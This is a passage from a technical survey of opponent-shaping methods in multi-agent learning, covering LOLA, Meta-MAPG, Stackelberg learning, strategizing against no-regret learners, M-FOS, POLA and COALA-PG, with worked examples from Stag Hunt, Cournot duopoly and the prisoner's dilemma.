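| Full Meta-MAPG | 42% (33–52) | 37% (28–47) |

Own learning made no difference to the success rate in either game. In Stag Hunt, this is because each player has only one parameter, and over one step own learning multiplies the player's gradient by a factor close to 1. This changes how fast the player moves but not in which direction. Peer learning can reverse the direction, as it did for the pair that started at 0.7.

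The intervals for Stag Hunt overlap slightly, but the comparison is stronger than the overlap suggests because the methods were run with common seeds. A second test, on a grid of 441 starting points, supports the same conclusion. The cooperative basin grew from 27.0% of the grid under the ordinary gradient to 42.6% under full Meta-MAPG. Based on the majority of runs at each point, 72 points switched from failure to success and none switched the other way. The switches were concentrated along the basin's old border, where a small change in direction can change the outcome.

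To check whether larger updates could explain the gain, Shcherbinin and colleagues also raised the ordinary learner's step size until its early updates were as large on average as Meta-MAPG's. It still reached cooperation from only 27.2% of the grid, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG. Increasing λ from 0 to 5 steadily raised the share of the grid that led to cooperation from 29.8% to 62.8%. These results are good evidence that the direction of the peer-learning term moves the border in Stag Hunt. There is no matching control for the prisoner's dilemma, where the relative gain was larger.

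They measured the angle between the first correction and the direction of joint hunting, not the alignment condition. The cosine of the angle averaged 0.83 over the grid, where 1 means the two directions coincide. The worked example shows that a correction can point towards the target everywhere and still fail the condition, so the measurement supports the proposed mechanism but does not confirm that the proposition applies.

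The choice of games limits the conclusion further. The outside criterion only counts successes and does not affect the updates. The peer-learning term follows each player's own payoff, which in both games happens to favour the equilibrium that the criterion selects. The experiments include no game like the modified Stag Hunt above, where the players' influence on each other favours the worse equilibrium. They also include no learner that only anticipates its partner's next step, although the calculation for LookAhead suggests that anticipation would not have moved the Stag Hunt border. Shcherbinin and colleagues do not state their Stag Hunt payoffs, so their percentages cannot be checked against calculations like this one.

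### Removing the term after entry

If the correction helps players into the right basin but displaces the resting point, they can use it until a handoff, then switch it off or reduce it quickly enough that its total remaining effect is finite. Shcherbinin and colleagues call this schedule "shape-then-cool" and prove that players who are inside the guaranteed ball at the handoff, and remain there, converge to the original equilibrium. The handoff can come at a fixed time or when an observable quantity, such as the rate of cooperation, reaches a chosen level.

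Unlike Stable Opponent Shaping, a time-based schedule does not fade out the indirect term whenever the players come near a poor equilibrium. However, the players may still be in a poor equilibrium's basin of attraction when the schedule removes the term, and the theorem then does not help them reach a better one.

In a test with 80 seeds and 2,000 steps of Stag Hunt, 25 runs reached cooperation with the ordinary gradient, 33 with a constant correction and 34 with shape-then-cool. Removing the correction did not reduce the number of cooperative runs, and keeping it did no visible harm. This is expected in Stag Hunt because both equilibria are at corners that a moderate indirect term does not move. A game with an equilibrium inside the range, such as the tandem game, would better test whether the schedule restores an equilibrium that a constant correction loses.

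### Neural networks

The evidence is much weaker for players controlled by neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran 25 seeds of each method on five tasks, using an approximate correction capped at the size of the ordinary gradient. In the cooking game Overcooked, they chose a kitchen where a counter separates two cooks and neither can make soup alone. The mean final scores were 4.77 with peer learning only, 3.10 with the ordinary gradient and 2.71 with full Meta-MAPG, but the median was zero for every method. One peer-learning run scored 117, and without it the peer-learning mean would be about 0.1. Four runs with the ordinary gradient passed the success threshold of 3, so by this measure it was more reliable than peer learning only.

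In Overcooked, none of the 25 shape-then-cool runs succeeded. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to players already in the right basin, but it shows that the theorem helps little when nobody can tell whether the players are in that basin.

The methods performed about equally on the other tasks. Three of these tasks required players to coordinate their movements or communicate. Every method succeeded in all runs of one, failed in all runs of another, and succeeded in 16 to 18 of 25 runs of the third. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method tested ended in mutual defection. Shcherbinin and colleagues describe this version as a short game without memory, in which mutual defection is the equilibrium, so it is a poor test of which equilibrium a method reaches.

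## From one learning step to a full best response

LOLA includes only one step of a rival's learning in the player's update. The rival keeps learning after that step, and if the player kept its own strategy fixed for long enough, many rivals would settle at a best response to it. The size of the indirect term therefore depends on how much of the rival's adjustment the player includes.

### Two firms choosing quantities

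In Cournot's duopoly model, two firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. Let the price minus the unit cost be 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), and its direct term is 1 − 2q₁ − q₂. Two naive learners settle at the Nash equilibrium, where each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9, or about 0.111. If each produced 1/4, they would share the monopoly profit and earn 0.125 each.

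Now suppose each firm expects its rival's output to change by r for every unit by which it changes its own. An extra unit then seems to lower the price by 1 + r instead of 1, and firm 1's gradient becomes

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ − rq₁

Setting this to zero with q₁ = q₂ gives each firm an output of 1/(3 + r) and a profit of (1 + r)/(3 + r)².

The original LOLA rule amounts to a belief of this kind. The mixed second derivative of firm 2's profit is −1, and each extra unit of q₂ lowers firm 1's profit by q₁, so the indirect term is αq₁. Firm 1 therefore behaves as if r were −α.

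A firm that looks further ahead expects a larger response. Each naive step of size α closes a fraction 2α of the gap between firm 2's output and its best response, which is (1 − q₁)/2. An extra unit from firm 1 lowers that best response by 1/2, so after k steps firm 2's output has changed by

r = −½ [1 − (1 − 2α)ᵏ]

The table uses α = 0.1. In the last two columns, firm 2 is a naive learner.

| Steps firm 1 follows | r | Output of each if both look ahead | Profit of each if both look ahead | Firm 1's profit if it alone looks ahead | Firm 2's profit in that case |
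|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.345 | 0.107 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| 5 | −0.34 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.081 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 0.392 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.069 |
| No limit | −0.50 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

If only firm 1 looks ahead, its profit rises as it looks further, until it accounts for firm 2's full response. Firm 1 then produces 1/2 and firm 2 produces 1/4, for profits of 0.125 and 0.0625. When both firms look ahead, they earn less the further they look. Each firm raises its output because it expects the other to cut back, and the same kind of expectation lowers payoffs in the tandem game.

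### The leader's gradient

A player who counts the whole response is a leader in the sense of a Stackelberg game, and its rival is a follower. To find the leader's gradient, let B(θ₁) be the follower's best response to θ₁. The follower's own gradient is zero there:

∂V₂/∂θ₂ = 0 at θ₂ = B(θ₁)

This has to stay true when θ₁ changes a little, so the total derivative of the left-hand side with respect to θ₁ must also be zero:

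∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ + (∂²V₂/∂θ₂²) B′(θ₁) = 0

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth B exists nearby as long as ∂²V₂/∂θ₂² is not zero (with several parameters, as long as that matrix is invertible). Solving for B′ and applying the chain rule to V₁(θ₁, B(θ₁)) gives the leader's gradient:

∂V₁/∂θ₁ − (∂²V₂/∂θ₂²)⁻¹ (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) (∂V₁/∂θ₂)

The second part is LOLA's indirect term with the look-ahead rate α replaced by −1/(∂²V₂/∂θ₂²), which is positive when the follower is at a maximum. Fiez and colleagues describe the replacement as a Newton step, whose length depends on the curvature of the payoff. In the quantity game the curvature is −2, so the rate is 1/2, and one step at that rate takes firm 2 to its best response from any starting output.

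The formula fails when the follower's payoff has no curvature in the follower's own action. With payoffs xy and −xy, for instance, the second derivative of player 2's payoff with respect to its own action is zero. Player 2 then has no single best response, and the leader's gradient does not exist, although LOLA's does.

The leader's gradient has no anticipation term because a follower already at its best response is not about to move. Leaving the term out matters if both firms try to lead. With the gradient above, each reacts to the other's actual output, and they settle at 0.4 each with profits of 0.08. If they include the anticipation term, each assumes that the other is about to drop to its best response, and each produces 1/2 whatever the other does. Total output is then 1 and neither earns anything. LOLA with all three terms behaves the same way at α = 1/2.

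### Why the leader has to learn slowly

A real follower needs time to reach its best response, and until then the leader's gradient is wrong. Fiez and colleagues therefore shrink both players' step sizes over time, the leader's fast enough that its ratio to the follower's tends to zero. The leader then moves so slowly that the follower is nearly always close to its best response.

The players may have noisy estimates of their gradients, provided the errors average to zero. The proofs also require that the follower's learning converge to its best response whenever the leader stands still. Under these conditions, Fiez and colleagues obtain different guarantees for different games:

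- In zero-sum games, every stable resting point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, and learners whose strategies stay bounded converge to one with probability 1.
- In other games, learners that start close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium are likely to end up near it, and there is a bound on that probability after finitely many steps. But learning can also settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, or go round in a cycle.

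The zero-sum result is stronger because a small movement by the follower near its best response does not change the leader's gradient. The two players' stability conditions can therefore be checked separately. A stable point must be a maximum for the follower, and also a maximum for the leader along the follower's response curve.

One of the earlier failures of naive learning looks less serious if player 2 always plays its best response. In that zero-sum game, player 1's payoff is x²/2 − 2xy + 3y²/2, and naive learners settle at x = y = 0, which is not a Nash equilibrium. Player 2's best response is y = 2x/3, which gives player 1 a payoff of −x²/6. Player 1 therefore does best at x = 0, so the point is a Stackelberg equilibrium with player 1 as leader. Fiez and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game with one parameter per player, a stable point that is not a Nash equilibrium is still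 a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower's payoff has a strict maximum there.

Learning slowly does not by itself make a player a leader. Two naive firms in the quantity game settle at outputs of 1/3 each, whichever learns more slowly, because neither takes the other's response into account. But if firm 1 uses the leader's gradient and firm 2 is naive, they reach outputs of 1/2 and 1/4 at any ratio of learning speeds, as long as the steps are small. Separating the speeds is meant for games that are less well behaved than this one.

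Fiez and colleagues simulated a version in which the price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost the leader 5 and the follower 2. With noisy gradients and the leader's steps shrinking faster than the follower's, the firms converged to the Stackelberg outputs of 46 for the leader and 26 for the follower, instead of the Nash outputs of 30.7 and 33.7. By the standard formulas, this raises the leader's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and cuts the follower's from about 1,133 to 676.

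A leader whose follower always has a unique best response never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its Nash strategy and get the same result. The follower can do worse than in the Nash equilibrium, as it does here, or better. In the earlier game where each player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, both receive 0 at the Nash equilibrium. A leader would choose x = 1 and the follower would reply with y = 1/2, giving the leader 0.5 and the follower 2.25.

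### Conjectures about a rival's response

In the quantity game, r is a conjectural variation of the kind economists have studied since work by Bowley in 1924, which Calderone cites. The outcome depends heavily on its value:

| What each firm expects its rival to do | r | Output of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match any change | +1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Not respond | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
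| Give its best response | −1/2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Offset any change exactly | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Setting r = 1/q − 3 makes any symmetric output q between 0 and 1/2 an equilibrium, with each firm maximising its profit given its conjecture. More generally, *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) notes that suitable conjectures can turn any point of a game into an equilibrium. A theory that allows every conjecture therefore cannot predict which outcome will occur.

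Deriving r from the rival's learning rule removes most of this freedom. If firm 2 is a naive learner and α is at most 1/2, r lies between −1/2 and 0 however many steps firm 1 follows. It cannot equal +1, the value that gives the monopoly output, because firm 2's gradient falls when firm 1 produces more. A firm that matches its rival must have a strategy that responds to past outputs, as tit-for-tat responds to past moves. However, learners can also reach collusive outcomes through the way they explore.

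Another way to narrow the choice is to require that conjectures be correct. Morri and colleagues credit this condition to Bresnahan's work of 1981. If firm 2 itself holds the conjecture r, it sets 1 − q₁ − (2 + r)q₂ to zero and produces (1 − q₁)/(2 + r). Its true response to a unit of firm 1's output is therefore −1/(2 + r), and firm 1's conjecture is correct only if

r = −1/(2 + r), or (r + 1)² = 0

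The only consistent linear conjecture is −1. Each firm then believes its rival will cancel any change in its output, so it treats the price as fixed and expands until the price equals its cost.

Firms that keep correcting their conjectures approach this outcome gradually. If both start with a conjecture of 0, each finds that a rival with that belief would respond by −1/2. A rival that believes −1/2 would respond by −2/3, and one that believes −2/3 would respond by −3/4. Each correction makes the firms' beliefs more accurate but lowers each firm's profit, which falls from 0.111 to 0.08, 0.061 and 0.049, and tends to zero. COLA's consistency equations, which apply the same requirement to single learning steps, also left the tandem riders worse off than at the game's equilibria.

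The consistent solution is also fragile. When total output is 1, the profit margin is zero, so a firm that believes every change will be offset expects to earn nothing at any output and has no reason to prefer 1/2. The condition Calderone uses to guarantee a strict optimum fails here. In more complicated games, consistent conjectures may not exist. Calderone shows that with quadratic costs, their existence depends on whether a pair of coupled matrix equations has a solution.

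### Influence on where learning ends

A best response is a poor forecast of a rival's behavior if the rival's learning could converge to several different outcomes. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1 if both choose Bach, the payoffs are reversed if both choose Stravinsky, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. If player 2 currently tends to choose Stravinsky, player 1 can choose it too and get 1 each round, or keep choosing Bach and get nothing until player 2 switches, then 2 each round after that.

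Discounting can make the wait look too expensive. If player 2 needs n rounds to change its mind, player 1 gains by waiting only if 2γⁿ is more than 1, which at γ = 0.96 means at most 16 rounds. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed maximising the average reward per round over an unlimited future instead:

ρ₁ = lim (1/T) E[reward₁ + … + rewardT] as T → ∞

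The subscripts inside the brackets count rounds. Any finite wait then does no harm, because only the rewards the players receive after learning has settled down matter.

Their method, FURTHER, treats the rivals' current policies as part of the state. A value function estimates how much better or worse than average the future will be from each state, so a player can see that moving a rival towards Bach is worth a temporary loss. FURTHER learns from observed play how the rival's policy tends to change, rather than differentiating through the rival's update.

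In the experiment, player 2 was a Q-learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. FURTHER kept playing Bach and consistently brought player 2 around to it over 20 runs. LILI, an earlier method that also models the rival's learning but discounts the future, often ended up at Stravinsky. Raising its discount factor did not fix this, because its value estimates became unstable as γ approached 1. When two copies of the same learner played a coordination game with a good and a bad equilibrium, FURTHER consistently reached the good one, while the other methods sometimes did not.

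The theory behind the method partly avoids the problem of basins by assumption. Kim and colleagues add enough noise to every player's updates that learning can move from any strategy to any other, and they let the noise fade. The long-run average then doesn't depend on where the players start. Over a realistic number of rounds, the average can still depend on the starting point, because a rival may take a very long time to leave a basin by chance.

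In what Kim and colleagues call an active equilibrium, every player maximises its long-run average, so no player can raise its average by changing its starting policy or its rule for updating that policy. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the policies never change. In the quantity game, a firm that faces a naive rival and must choose one output permanently would choose 1/2 and earn the leader's profit of 0.125.

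When both firms can choose their update rules, many more outcomes are possible. Suppose each produces 1/4 until the other departs, then switches permanently to 1/2. A firm that departs can earn at most 0.0625 a round from then on, so neither does, and both earn 0.125. Two firms that produce 1/3 and never update are also in an active equilibrium, with 0.111 each. Active equilibrium therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium learning will reach, and neither does the folk theorem.

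*Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*, a companion paper by Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), argues that active equilibria are preferable to Nash equilibria. In Bach or Stravinsky, players whose update rules make them alternate get 1.5 each. In a prisoner's dilemma with a limited number of rounds, an update rule that copies the other player's last move sustains cooperation, whereas the only Nash equilibrium is to defect throughout. This advantage comes largely from the definitions. An update rule that reads the last round and sets the next move is a strategy with one round of memory, and in an endless game such strategies already support cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. In a game with a known last round, a player would still gain by defecting in that round, but the gain doesn't affect the long-run average because any single round has no weight in it.

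### Rivals that minimise regret

So far the leader has needed to know how its rival learns, or at least to observe it. No-regret learners, a large class, are predictable enough without that. A learner's regret is what its best single action would have earned over the whole game, against the same moves by its rival, minus what the learner actually earned. A no-regret learner keeps its regret small relative to the number of rounds T, so its regret per round tends to zero.

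The quantity game shows why a leader can rely on this. If firm 1 holds its output at 1/2, firm 2's profit is 1/16 − (q₂ − 1/4)². Firm 2's regret is the sum of the squared gaps between q₂ and 1/4, so if it is a no-regret learner, the average squared gap tends to zero. Firm 1's average profit then tends to 0.125, whichever no-regret algorithm firm 2 uses.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove this for any two-player game with finitely many actions in which the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. They call the learner's opponent the optimiser. Let V be the leader's value, the most the optimiser could earn per round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the learner respond. The optimiser plays that strategy, changed slightly so that the response it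 wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. Every other response then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose one only in a vanishing share of rounds. The optimiser can get as close to V as it likes, and it needs to know only the learner's payoffs, not its parameters or step size.

Whether the optimiser can earn more than V depends on the learner. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is far below another's. Deng and colleagues built a game in which this behaviour hurts the learner. The optimiser chooses a row, its payoff comes first in each cell, and ε is a small positive number.

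| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's value is 0. The optimiser wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, but if the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If the optimiser plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average.

Against a mean-based learner, the optimiser can instead play Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half the learner settles on Left, and the optimiser gets about 0. By halfway, Left's total payoff is slightly positive, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −T/2. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below Right's. Middle now earns 1 a round, but takes the whole second half to make up its deficit. The learner therefore plays Right almost until the end,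 and the optimiser gets 2 a round, for an average of about 1 over the game.

The learner's ordinary regret is low, since no single action would have earned it much more. But in the rounds when it played Right, it earned 0 and would have earned 1 by playing Middle. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake by comparing the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action with another in every round in which it played that action.

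Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret limits the optimiser to V. In the rounds when such a learner plays a given action, that action is close to a best response to the optimiser's average play in those rounds. By definition, no strategy earns the optimiser more than V against a best response. Ordinary no-regret learners with two actions also limit the optimiser to V, because for them the two kinds of regret are equivalent. In constant-sum games, any no-regret learner does so.

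Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, compare replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, with a variant that anticipates where payoffs are heading. They prove that the variant earns at least as much on every path of payoffs. The proof compares the two learners on the same path, but an optimiser would choose a different path for each. The result therefore leaves out the rival's indirect influence and doesn't establish that anticipation protects a learner from an optimiser.

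### Several learners, and the cost of planning

The leader's guarantee weakens when it faces more than one learner, because the learners also respond to each other. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a small counterexample. One learner chooses Top or Bottom, the other chooses Left or Right, and each gets 1 at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise. The leader has only one action and gets 1 at Bottom-Right and 0 at Top-Left. The leader's value is 1 if it may assume that the learners pick the equilibrium it prefers. But two no-regret learners that begin at Top-Left can stay there forever, and the leader then gets 0.

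Even if the leader's value is defined by the learners' worst equilibrium, the optimiser may not secure it. D'Andrea changes the optimiser's payoffs so that every equilibrium between the learners gives it 0, and constructs no-regret learners that cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left. The optimiser gets −1 at Bottom-Left and so averages −1/3. It has only one action in these examples and cannot influence the learners, so the examples concern what it can count on more than how well it can steer. If the learners avoid a slightly weaker form of swap regret, the optimiser can still secure the value it would get at their worst correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium the players' moves may depend on each other, as they do in the cycle, but no player would gain by consistently replacing one of its actions with another.

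Even with a single learner whose rule the optimiser knows exactly, finding the best plan can be impractical. Deng and colleagues showed that planning against a mean-based learner amounts to steering its state, which is the total payoff so far of each of its actions, but they left open how to do this optimally. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total reward within cT of the best possible over T rounds, for some positive constant c. The worst-case shortfall per round therefore does not shrink as the game gets longer. Earlier work had shown this for multiplicative weights when the optimiser cannot randomise. The new proof covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the optimiser can randomise.

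The proof takes a known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected, and turns it into a game. The optimiser must invest in a point before collecting a reward from it, and investing in two connected points makes the learner respond in ways that limit the reward. The number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds, so the result does not rule out good plans for a small fixed game like the one with three columns.

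Zero-sum games are much easier. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimiser who plays a best response to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible plan. Planning ahead can earn more, but with a typical step size of about 1/√T over T rounds, the total gain grows only like √T, so the gain per round goes to zero. In other games, planning ahead can be worth a fixed amount every round, and the hardness result applies there. The leader's value is still easy to compute, because linear programming can find the best mixed strategy to commit to.

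## Estimating the indirect term without seeing the rival's learning

Computing LOLA's indirect term exactly requires the rival's parameters, payoff function and learning rule, as well as second derivatives of the rival's payoff, whereas a leader facing a no-regret learner needs to know only the learner's payoffs. There is a formula for these derivatives in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not for games with many states played by neural networks. A rival may also have good reason to hide its parameters. In either case, players must estimate the term from play.

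### Second derivatives from samples of play

Foerster and colleagues derived a way to estimate the mixed second derivative without a formula for the payoffs:

∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = E[R₂(τ) × ∇₁ log π₁(τ) × ∇₂ log π₂(τ)]

Here τ is the record of an episode, R₂(τ) is player 2's total payoff in it, and π₁(τ) and π₂(τ) are the probabilities that each player makes its recorded moves. The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The formula holds because the players choose their moves independently, so the probability of a record has a separate factor for each player. Differentiating once in θ₁ and once in θ₂ then gives one log-derivative for each player. To get the indirect term, player 1 multiplies the result by the look-ahead rate and by an estimate of ∂V₁/∂θ₂, which it can also compute from samples.

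The estimate of the second derivative is right on average, but individual samples vary widely. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1/2 in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each log-derivative is then 2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. With the usual payoffs, the four possible samples are −4 if both cooperate, 0 if only player 1 does, 12 if only player 2 does and −8 if neither does. Their average is 0, the correct value, but their standard deviation is about 7.5. Even with 4,000 episodes, the batch size that Foerster and colleagues used, the average would typically be off by about 0.12.

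"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA, 2018) tested the estimator in the Coin Game, where a red player and a blue player move around a small grid picking up red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two players who take every coin they can reach average 0 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA learners had access to each other's true parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour.

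When the players had to rely on models fitted to each other's moves and updated during play, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. Players who picked up coins indiscriminately would take about half in their own colour, so the fitted models preserved only about a third of the improvement. The models also removed only the need to know the rival's parameters. Player 1 still had to know player 2's rewards and assume that player 2 followed a gradient.

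### Errors that more samples do not average out

LOLA's one-step formula multiplies two estimates. If they come from separate samples of play, their product is unbiased. Looking several steps ahead causes problems, because the player must first estimate the rival's future parameters and then compute a gradient at that estimate.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that an unbiased estimate of the new parameters can still give a biased gradient. Suppose player 1's gradient is y², where y is the rival's parameter after its next step, and the true value of y will be 1. If player 1's estimate of y is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, it is right on average, but the average of y² is 2, twice the true gradient. For K steps of size α, Liu and colleagues bound this bias by a multiple of K αᴷ σ/√n, where σ measures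 the noise in the rival's estimated gradient and n is the number of sampled episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes.

Software can introduce a second bias, because many programs compute second derivatives by automatically differentiating a sampled objective twice, which can give the wrong answer even on average. Each additional learning step multiplies the result by another of these faulty derivatives. Liu and colleagues find that the bias grows like (K − 1)Δᴷ⁻¹, where K is the number of learning steps and Δ is the error in one derivative, so it disappears when K = 1. They tested corrections in several environments, including one that reused earlier play to reduce noise when LOLA learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The corrections reduced the bias and improved rewards.

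All these errors are measured against a rival that takes exact gradient steps. A real rival usually learns from samples too, so even a perfect estimate of this gradient would describe a somewhat idealised one.

### Dependence on the parameters

A player's prediction of its rival's learning step also depends on how the rival's strategy is parameterized. Suppose player 2 controls y but stores it as z, with y = 2z. The slope of V₂ in z is twice its slope in y, and each unit of z moves y by 2, so a gradient step of size α in z moves y four times as far as the same step in y. This makes LOLA's indirect term four times as large, although the game and both strategies are the same. A change of parameters that stretches some directions more than others also changes the direction of the predicted step.

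In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed that the way a strategy is parameterized can determine which equilibrium LOLA reaches. Their players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had five parameters, which a sigmoid function turned into probabilities of cooperating in five situations. With suitable settings, LOLA always found tit-for-tat. Zhao and colleagues then changed the parameters so that raising the one for "I cooperated and my rival defected" also lowered the sigmoid's inputs for the other four situations by twice as much. The players could still use every strategy, but LOLA didn't find tit-for-tat in any run. When the players were neural networks, LOLA found tit-for-tat if the benefit of cooperation was high but not if it was low.

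The problem is worse when player 1 has to fit a model of its rival, because LOLA's update then depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the fitting happens to produce.

Their alternative, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures the size of a step by how much it changes behaviour. With losses L₁ and L₂ and current policies π₁ and π₂, player 1 chooses the new policy π that minimises

L₁(π, ρ(π)) + β₁ D(π₁, π)

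where ρ(π) is the policy ρ that minimises

L₂(π, ρ) + β₂ D(π₂, ρ)

D measures how far two policies' action probabilities differ, and β₁ and β₂ set the penalties for moving away from the current policies. Player 1 thus predicts that player 2 will respond to π with its own penalised improvement. Because every term depends only on behaviour, Zhao and colleagues could prove that two sets of parameters with the same behaviour still behave the same after the update, provided each minimisation has a unique solution. LOLA is the special case that replaces the losses with first-order approximations and D with the squared distance between parameters.

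Exact POLA usually takes too much computation, so its practical versions approximate each minimisation with repeated gradient steps. POLA players using recurrent networks with memory of the whole game almost always cooperated with each other in the prisoner's dilemma and usually defected against a player who always defected. LOLA players often learned to defect. POLA players that had to fit models of each other did about as well in the prisoner's dilemma as those that did not, and cooperated slightly less in the Coin Game.

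POLA needs many sampled games per update and still differentiates through the rival's predicted learning. It also predicts the same step for any parameterization of the same rival policy. If the real rival follows an ordinary gradient, its step depends on the parameterization, so POLA will sometimes predict the wrong step.

### Treating each episode as a move

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, a method that avoids differentiating the rival's learning rule. Player 1 plays a larger game in which each step is a whole episode of the original one. The state is both players' current policies, player 1's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its payoff in that episode. The rival learns in its usual way between moves, and player 1 treats this learning as part of the environment. A general-purpose algorithm can then train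 player 1 to maximise its total payoff over many episodes.

In small games, M-FOS takes both players' policies as input. It doesn't need the rival's payoffs or learning rule, since it can discover by trial and error how the rival learns. In the Coin Game, it doesn't need the rival's parameters either. One network processes the record of the last episode and sends a summary to a second network, which plays the next episode.

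Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy changes at each update, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and keeps the best. The table gives payoffs per round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaged over 100 episodes, with M-FOS's payoff first.

| Rival | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
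|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.75, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |

LOLA earned −1.30 against a naive learner, which earned −1.52. M-FOS did better because it could plan over the whole course of the rival's learning. It first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to sustain it. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm.

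M-FOS must observe many complete courses of learning before it can improve its own policy, and what it learns may not work on a rival with a different learning rule. When two M-FOS players train against each other, each also makes the other's larger game unstable. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by starting each player against naive learners and gradually replacing them with other M-FOS players.

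*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHAPER, which combines M-FOS's two networks into one recurrent network. The network keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only after a whole series of them, so the memory can cover both the current game and the rival's changes across games. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earn more, so the method needs no derivative of anyone's payoff.

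In a test of the longer memory's value, the rival in a prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER scored −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 when it lost its memory between episodes. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate, SHAPER scored 22.4 and its naive rival 21.5, while two naive learners scored 5.6 each. M-FOS scored 15.5 in the same game and its rival 23.9, so SHAPER took a larger share of a larger total.

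Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game is a poor test of these methods. A network with no memory of earlier moves scored 5.4 there, compared with SHAPER's 4.6. The positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just defected, so a player can retaliate without memory. An experienced player can also take every coin before a beginner reaches one, which prevents the beginner from learning. High scores against new learners in the Coin Game are therefore weak evidence of shaping.

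### Learning from batches of games

Rivals that learn from samples usually play many games in parallel and update once on the whole batch. A move in one game then affects how the rival plays in all of them. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived a gradient for this setting, called COALA-PG. Suppose the rival plays B games at a time and updates after each batch. The gradient of player 1's average payoff per game is the expected sum, over all its moves in all B games, of

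∇ log π(move | history) × (1/B) × [rest of this episode's reward in the same game + later episodes' rewards in all B games]

The history includes earlier episodes, so player 1 can observe how the rival has been learning. The first reward in the brackets is the usual consequence of a move, and the second depends on the rival's learning.

For example, suppose B is 100 and a cooperative move lowers player 1's payoff in the current game by 1 point. Through the rival's next update, the move raises player 1's later payoff by 0.02 points in each of the 100 games. These gains total 2 points, so COALA-PG makes the move more likely. A rule that credits the move only with rewards from its own game would include the loss of 1 point but a gain of only 0.02, and so would make the move less likely.

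COALA-PG is unbiased because it applies the standard policy-gradient theorem to a single-player problem that includes the rival's learning in the environment. It needs no second derivatives and no access to the rival's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. The environment also includes the noise in the rival's updates, so the gradient accounts for a rival that learns from samples, unlike the idealised rival in the bias analysis above. Meulemans and colleagues show that a version of LOLA with several look-ahead steps is a special case.

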